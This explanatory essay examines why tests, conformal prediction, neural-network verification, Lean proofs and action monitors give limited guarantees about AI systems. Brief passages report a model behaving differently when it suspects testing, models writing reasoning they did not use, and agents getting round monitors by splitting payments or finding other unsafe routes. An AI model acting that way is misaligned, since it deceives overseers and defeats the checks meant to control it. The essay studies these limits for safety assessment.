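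These times assume a system that makes ten decisions per second. If it made one decision per day, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of a million years. Testing is therefore more practical for systems that make few critical decisions. But Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. This is also true of much of the work people give to language models.

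Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a tester should expect after a test without failures. If she knew nothing about the system beforehand, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

In one example, a system that has lasted 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. In another, a tester who runs a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably last a million only if she already more or less believed this, so most of her confidence has to come from evidence other than the test.

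In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that faster and cheaper computers have made much larger tests feasible. The limit may then be how far people can trust the software that runs the tests and the procedure that grades the answers. If a grader always misses one kind of error, three billion passed tests cannot show how often that error occurs.

### From usual success to dependable success

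Current AI systems are often far from the reliability that these calculations concern. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%.

METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. For this model, the odds are even at 60 minutes and four to one at 15, so they are 60/t to one for a task of t minutes. On this curve, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less, and 99.9% only on tasks of less than four seconds.

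These last two figures are extrapolations, and a small set of tasks can't confirm them. Even 200 successes in a row would only rule out failure rates above 1.5%. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but the gap between their 50% and 99% horizons depends on the slope of the curve. With the same slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes.

### What the bound assumes

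The rule of three depends on five assumptions, and current AI systems have broken each of them.

1. **The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.** GPT-5.2 did worse on ARC puzzles when researchers replaced the digits with other symbols.
2. **The tests are independent.** GPT-6 Astra's success on open conjectures seemed to depend much more on the conjecture than on the attempt, so repeated attempts at one problem reveal little about other problems.
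3. **The system stays the same.** Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly with the harness, although its weights stayed the same.
4. **The grading is correct.** An AI judge accepted more than twice as many of Claude Opus 4.8's freelance projects as people did.
5. **The system behaves the same way in tests as in use.** In Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

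The bound can be much weaker if the test results are not independent. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 300 puzzles with ten versions each, and a system that passes one version of a puzzle always passes the other nine. The tester then has only 300 independent results, so she can rule out only failure rates above 1%, rather than those above 0.1%.

Testers can reduce some of these problems by sampling real requests, freezing the software and having several people grade the answers. It is harder to ensure that a system behaves the same way outside a test if it can recognise when it is being tested.

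### Why an unknown method blocks extrapolation

The rule of three applies to untested inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the tests. Even then, it does not identify which of them will cause failures.

Imagine two programs that identify leap years. One uses the full rule, and the other checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. A tester tries both on every year from 1901 to 2099. Both are right every time, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year. But 2100 is not a leap year, so the program with the shorter rule will get it wrong.

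The two programs have identical test results, so no analysis of those results can show which one to trust in 2100. The tester could tell immediately by reading the programs, but if she can't read them, she can guarantee their behavior only for the years she tested.

The general argument goes as follows:

1. A test shows what a system does on the tested inputs.
2. For any untested input, some possible system would produce the same test results and fail on that input.
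3. A guarantee for that input therefore needs a reason to rule out such systems.
4. A known algorithm provides this reason if it is correct for every input and the system carries it out reliably.
5. When nobody knows the system's method, this reason is missing.

Step 4 requires reliable execution as well as a correct algorithm. The models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment had the correct algorithm in their prompt but still failed on larger puzzles.

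Engineers sometimes have other reasons to extrapolate. If a bridge holds 40 tonnes, it will almost certainly hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this kind of argument needs a known source of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly. Software usually has neither, because its failures come from particular combinations of conditions. The same seems to be true of language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs but had trouble with some much smaller versions.

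A tester might also argue that a new system resembles earlier ones that worked. Littlewood and Strigini object that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Even if the resemblance were perfect, a short record of success would support only a modest claim. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

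Models can write reasoning steps that they did not use to reach their answers, so their written reasoning does not reliably reveal their algorithms. Interpretability research could provide better evidence, but it currently explains only part of what large models do. A system with an unknown method may still work on unfamiliar inputs, but nobody yet has good enough grounds to guarantee that it will.

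### Sets of answers and the option to abstain

A system that sometimes makes mistakes may still be useful if it can indicate when it is unsure. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It works however the model produces those scores.

Suppose a model sorts a company's letters into billing, repairs and sales, and gives each department a probability. The company wants sets of departments that include the right one at least 80% of the time.

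1. **Score past cases.** The company takes nine letters whose right department it knows. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right department. In order, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80.
2. **Choose a threshold.** With nine past letters and one new one, there are ten letters in total. Eighty per cent of ten is eight, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.55.
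3. **Build the set.** For a new letter, the company keeps every department whose score is at most 0.55, which means a probability of at least 0.45. If the model gives billing 0.50, repairs 0.46 and sales 0.04, the set contains billing and repairs.

The guarantee holds because the new letter's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. The score has an eight-in-ten chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set includes the right department. The places are equally likely only if the new letter comes from the same source as the old ones.

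The company could let the system send a letter on only when the set contains one department, and give the rest to a person. But the 80% applies to all the letters together, and the rate may be lower for those the system handles alone. Suppose 70 out of 100 letters get a set with one department and 30 get a set with two. If the right department is in 80 of the sets, including all 30 with two departments, the system is right on only 50 of the 70 letters it handles alone, or 71%. To guarantee an accuracy rate for those letters, the company has to test them separately.

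An average can also hide poor results for some groups. If 90% of the letters are in English and 10% are in Welsh, the sets could include the right department for 85% of the English letters and only 35% of the Welsh ones, which still averages 80%. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of letters changes, which is a distribution shift. If Welsh letters later make up half the post, the average falls to 60%, although the model and the threshold haven't changed.

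The promise is also an average over all the thresholds that different samples of past letters might have produced. The long-run rate for a particular threshold will often be ten or more percentage points away from 80% if the sample has only nine letters, but usually within a point or two if it has 1,000. The method also requires somebody to know the right answers to the past cases, so it offers little help with ill-defined tasks.

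### People, medicines and AlphaFold are opaque too

People rely on many things that they don't fully understand. Patients trust surgeons whose brains nobody can read, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Biologists use AlphaFold without knowing what associations it relies on. People may likewise be able to trust language models without knowing how they reason. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to dwell on how they do it.

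The track records of surgeons, medicines and AlphaFold are a kind of test, so the rule of three applies to them too. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be almost one in a thousand, which is why some harms appear only after a medicine goes on sale. A language model can build a track record much faster than a surgeon because it can handle far more cases. The important difference is that a medicine stays the same for decades, while developers replace or update their models every few months. If a model stayed unchanged and its users reliably reported its failures, people could come to trust it in much the same way as they trust a medicine.

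Another reply is that we know the limits of medicines, AlphaFold and people better than those of language models. Doctors know the safe dose of a medicine and many of the drugs that interact with it. AlphaFold comes with accuracy estimates and a warning about using it to predict the effects of mutations. People are less predictable, but experience shows which skills usually go together. A surgeon who can transplant a kidney, for example, can also stitch a cut. Related skills go together less reliably in language models, as their uneven results on different puzzles showed. This is a better reason to trust language models less, though it would weaken if researchers learned to map the models' limits.

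Whether errors are independent also matters. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, so a majority vote would be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption with 27 separately written versions of a program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

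Testing for a shared weakness is also difficult. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

People wrote all 27 programs, so human errors aren't independent either. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder for everyone. But two surgeons probably differ more than two copies of the same model do. Replacing 1,000 surgeons with one model could leave the average failure rate unchanged but cause the same mistake in every hospital at once.

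A modest guarantee can be enough when people fail fairly often at the same task. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk in some tasks. If surgeons fail in one operation out of 100, about 300 representative tests without a failure would show that the robot does better, provided its failures are no more harmful.

People don't need a guarantee about a system if they can check each output before relying on it. A biologist can test an AlphaFold prediction in the laboratory, for example, and a program can check some proofs written by a language model. Not knowing how a system reasons is a greater problem when people have to act on an answer without such a check, as they do with much medical, legal and personal advice.

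### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators dealt with this problem long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini criticised DO-178B, then the standard for aircraft software, for accepting evidence of good development practice when nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate. They argued that good practice makes reliable software more likely but doesn't establish how often that software will fail.

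This approach is harder to apply to learned components, because engineers can't trace the components' behaviour back to written requirements in the usual way. In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on sample data will perform adequately on new data, according to Aviation Today (2021). The agency proposed "learning assurance", which adds checks on the training data and the learning process to the usual checks on software.

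EASA (2026) now expects evidence that a learned component performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. For a camera system that helps a pilot find the runway, this domain might specify the weather, the light and the types of runway. The agency suggests that regulators ask applicants:

- how they selected and labelled the data, and whether it represents the conditions of use
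- whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions
- how they verified performance on new data and under disturbances
- how they will detect changes in the data or a decline in performance after the system enters service
- what the human operator has to do, and whether this is realistic

These questions closely match the assumptions behind the rule of three. EASA asks applicants for explanations that suit the use and the risk, and for more evidence where people rely more heavily on the system. It does not ask them to explain every step of a network's computation.

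According to Stefani (2026), EASA's guidance requires applicants to show that they have covered the operational domain completely. This is difficult because a domain with ten conditions and five possible values for each would have nearly ten million combinations. According to *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), certification guidance also calls for monitoring during operation to check that conditions still match the training data. Such a monitor can warn the crew when the guarantee no longer applies, but it can't extend the guarantee to the new conditions.

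Much of this framework is not yet binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and published a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposed specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave generative AI, which includes language models, for later. Under the framework, a tool may not need its own approval if its users fully and independently verify every output.

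## Can proofs or outside checks supply the guarantee?

A test covers only the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every input of a stated kind. Engineers can try to prove a property of the network, which would then hold for all its future answers. They can also have a program check each answer before anyone relies on it, without examining the network.

### Bounds on a very small network

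Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a network with two ReLU units and one input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is 0.7, the units give 0.7 and 0. If x is −0.7, they give 0 and 0.7. The network drops the sign of x, so y never exceeds 1.

A computer can't try every number between −1 and 1, so verification tools work with ranges. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, goes as follows:

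1. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1.
2. Since −x is also between −1 and 1, ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1.
3. The sum of two numbers between 0 and 1 is between 0 and 2.

The conclusion that y is at most 2 is true but loose. y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. If the specification requires y to stay below 1.5, the network meets it, but interval arithmetic can't prove that.

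Splitting the range of x at zero solves the problem. When x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0 and y equals x. When x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1.

This proof is exact, but it has two cases instead of one. In a larger network, every unit that might be zero or positive can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

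Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most experts doubt that one exists. But many networks are easier than the worst case. The researchers' program, Reluplex, delayed splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible, and it verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each.

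### From images to language

Verification tools have improved since then, and their developers compare them in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams ran their tools on 25 sets of problems, using computers of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Tools can now handle image networks much larger than those Reluplex could handle, but mostly for a property called local robustness.

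For example, a tool might take one photo of a stop sign and prove that no small change to the brightness of its pixels changes the network's label. This guarantee is universal, but it covers only that photo and others almost identical to it. It also doesn't establish that the original label was right.

Language models are harder to verify because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten tokens long. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that a verifier with access only to a model's outputs would, in the worst case, have to try every input. A proof needs some structure that lets it cover many inputs at once.

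Their own method is meant to create this structure by approximating a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a numerical weight for each move between them. But building the automaton requires filling in a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two tokens, the table would have about six billion billion entries. A further procedure uses samples to test whether a model's outputs are close to the automaton's, so its guarantee is statistical rather than universal.

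Language models also lack a suitable specification. Local robustness makes sense for photos because a tiny change in brightness doesn't change what a photo shows, but adding the word "not" to a text can reverse the right answer. Ill-defined tasks have no full specification.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Knowing how a network works can reduce the number of cases in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights. Each network received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to name the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

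The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number in a sequence. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token influences its output. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and then copied what they attended to. For the sequence 5, 9, 20, 12, almost all the attention goes to 20, so the network outputs 20.

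They then used this explanation to prove lower limits on each network's accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group and bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
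| The same, without the adjustment described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof works because the network's output is a weighted mixture of contributions from the four numbers, so if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original. For 5, 9, 20, 12, the simpler sequences keep 20 as the largest number and 12 as the last, and fill the remaining places without using both 5 and 9.

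The adjustment in the table addresses a weakness that interval arithmetic also has. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Finding the lowest value of each part separately takes less computation, but those values may occur at different values of y, while in the real network both parts share the same y. If the researchers know that g depends mostly on y and hardly on z, they can move g's average for each y into the first part, which leaves little in the second part to cause an error. This doubled the accuracy that the proof established, with about the same amount of computation.

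Shorter proofs used more of the explanation but guaranteed lower accuracies. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation guaranteed higher accuracies. For instance, some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it. These proofs guaranteed higher accuracies for networks where the assumption was closer to the truth.

For this task, ordinary testing gives a tighter limit on the failure rate than the 34-million-operation proof, which allows up to 4.7%. A typical network would make about eight mistakes on 10,000 random sequences, which would let us say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.15% of the time. The proof removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but its limit is far above the very low failure rates that would take too long to confirm by testing.

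The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that the leftover errors were small in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. When they simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established almost nothing.

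### Larger networks

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends this work to language models. Previously, people had to write a new proof for each network and task. The new method uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the language model in terms of features shared across its layers, and a general procedure for turning that description into a proof.

The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

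error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in every layer, an early error could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. In practice the errors may partly cancel out, but we can't assume this in the proof without knowing why it happens.

The researchers tried the method on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The limits were useful within single layers but too loose to guarantee anything for the whole model. One source of error is that several features influence the same unit at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the influence on a unit. Training the crosscoder to keep features apart raised this share to 80%, but made its description of the model's internal states somewhat less accurate.

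Other researchers are applying verification tools to smaller claims about how a network works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for a part of a network that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an observation about attention on one input and proves that it holds for small changes to that input. Such results could make explanations more dependable, but they cover only limited ranges of inputs.

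### What a proof assistant checks

Checking an answer can be much easier than proving something about the system that produced it. Lean, the language in which programs checked several of the mathematical results of 2026, is a good example. A Lean proof goes through four stages:

1. A person or model writes the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or model writes a proof, often with automated tools that fill in routine steps.
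3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules, the axioms and earlier theorems.

The steps in proving 2 + 2 = 4 are 2 + 2 = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4, and each applies a definition. The kernel checks steps in the same way in a proof with millions of lines. It rejects any invalid step, whether the author reasons well or guesses. Users still have to trust the kernel, the computer and the axioms, but these are the same for every proof.

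They also have to check that the formal theorem says what they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this may write a theorem that means something different from the one on paper. A theorem can also contain conditions that no number satisfies, such as n > 3 and n < 2. Lean will accept a proof that all such numbers are prime, because there are none.

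Specifications for programs have the same weakness. Suppose someone requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and a proof assistant can confirm this. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Checking a theorem's statement is usually less work than checking its proof. For example, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture relies on advanced number theory, but the conjecture is only about points and distances. People can read the statement and its definitions and leave the proof to the kernel. This works less well when the theorem depends on many new definitions, or when a company publishes hundreds of results at once.

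### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

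OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14 because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

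Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit.

One day was far too short for anyone to read the collection, so three withdrawals out of 722 can't be treated as an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. A Lean proof would protect against an invalid step such as a wrong sign, but some of the revisions concerned statements and hypotheses, and a person still has to judge what the theorem should say.

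A Lean proof may also differ from the paper published with it. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the kernel's check supports the theorem but not the written proof.

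### Where the specification comes from

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ranks checks by where their standard comes from. At the lowest level, the standard comes from the model itself. Higher up, it comes from fixed rules, then from independent evidence such as a known answer, and then from a formal system that can settle a property completely. Lean ranks near the top as a proof checker, but if a language model also wrote the theorem, the choice of what to prove ranks at the bottom.

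In one of Yin's case studies, a checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model it was supposed to check gave it the wrong subproblems. Its verdicts on those subproblems were accurate but did not answer the original question.

Yin also distinguishes correctness from completeness. Suppose a model has to find every solution of x³ = 4x and answers 0 and 2. Substitution confirms both but can't reveal the missing solution, −2. Finding it requires an argument that covers all possible solutions, which is available in algebra but not, for example, in medical diagnosis.

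The paper is mainly conceptual, and Yin assessed 11 of its 17 example papers only from their abstracts. In two of its four case studies, adding verification did not improve accuracy. Its ranking is therefore more useful as a set of questions to ask about a checker than as evidence of how well checkers perform.

### How long does a generate-and-check loop take?

When a checker rejects an answer, the model can try again. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, calculate how long retrying takes when a model writes software that a program must prove correct. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats) and completing the proof.

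Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and a failed attempt leaves the chance unchanged. If E is the average number of attempts a stage takes, then

E = 1 + (1 − δ)E

because the model always makes one attempt and, if it fails, is back where it started. This gives E = 1/δ, and the four stages take 4/δ attempts on average. If δ is 0.5, that is eight attempts. As long as δ is above zero, the process finishes eventually with probability 1.

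The calculation is correct, but it relies mainly on δ staying the same from one attempt to the next. A model may instead repeat its mistake every time, as o4-mini often did on the hardest moves in Checker Jumping.

The chance of passing a stage also differs between tasks. Suppose a model passes each stage 90% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 45%, so the formula predicts about nine attempts per task. But the model would finish half the tasks in between four and five attempts on average and never finish the rest. GPT-6 Astra's results on open conjectures looked more like this split than like a constant chance of success.

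Dantas and colleagues take their example values of δ, from 0.36 to 0.88, from earlier studies. At least some of these values are the share of different problems that a system solved on its first attempt. The formula requires the chance that another attempt at the same problem will succeed, which these shares do not measure.

The researchers ran 90,000 simulated trials, and all of them finished. But the simulation drew random numbers from the same probability model that the formula describes, so its agreement with the formula confirms the arithmetic and provides no evidence about language models. The researchers leave tests on real language models to future work and suggest monitoring δ in case it changes.

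The paper also gives a formula for setting time limits, but it is too optimistic, and an engineer who relied on it would set the limit too short. With δ at 0.5, the formula puts the chance of needing more than ten attempts below 1%. The actual chance is 176/1,024, or about 17%, because the process needs more than ten attempts if three or fewer of the first ten succeed.

Even a correct time limit would not show that the specification is right. A loop that checks only that the output is in ascending order could finish on the first attempt with a program that returns an empty list.

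### Proofs about the world

Some researchers want to extend this approach from mathematics and software to AI systems that act in the world. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues that Gross and colleagues cite as a motivation for their own work, combines three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
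- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally in the form of a proof

For a system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that blood sugar never fall below a certain level. The verifier would then check whether a planned dose meets that requirement in every situation the model allows.

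Andrew Dickson objected in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", also from 2024, that a proof establishes facts about a mathematical model, not about the world. If the model of the patient leaves out an illness that changes the effect of insulin, the proof remains valid but the dose may still be dangerous. Dickson also argued that the AI threats people fear most involve systems such as human biology, which nobody can model in enough detail.

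The proposal does not require a perfect world model. A model can include uncertainty, and a guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. Supporters can also reply that all engineering relies on models. A proof at least makes the assumptions explicit, so people can examine them and instruments can detect when they no longer hold.

That reply is convincing where the relevant science is well established and the range of actions is narrow. The adding circuit and perhaps the insulin pump qualify. A general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people does not, because no mathematical model predicts what those people will do with its answers. The dispute is therefore largely about how many important uses of AI resemble the pump, which a better theorem prover or a more capable language model can't settle by itself.

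### Checking actions before they happen

A more limited approach is to check an agent's actions as it works. The agent proposes an action, such as a payment, and separate software called a monitor compares it with a set of rules. The monitor then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person.

An outside check can provide a universal guarantee without any knowledge of how the agent reasons. If every payment has to pass through a monitor that works correctly and rejects amounts above £500, the agent can't make a payment above £500. But it could still send £600 as two payments of £300. A rule about the daily total would prevent this only if someone had thought of it in advance.

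Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. They found that monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. However, its guarantees covered only single actions or short sequences.

In another study, agents used software tools to carry out transactions for customers. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Blocking 94% is also far from a guarantee. If an agent attempts 20 unsafe actions and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of catching each one, it will catch all 20 only about 29% of the time.

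Language models also made mistakes when writing the rules. On one benchmark, they translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. A monitor with a mistranslated rule would enforce the wrong requirement every time.

Dantas and colleagues found no method that was reliable, complete and practical for large systems, captured the intended meaning, and left the agent useful. They give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow areas. The result on customer transactions shows that blocking unsafe actions can leave an agent almost useless, but because it comes from a single study, it doesn't show how often this happens.
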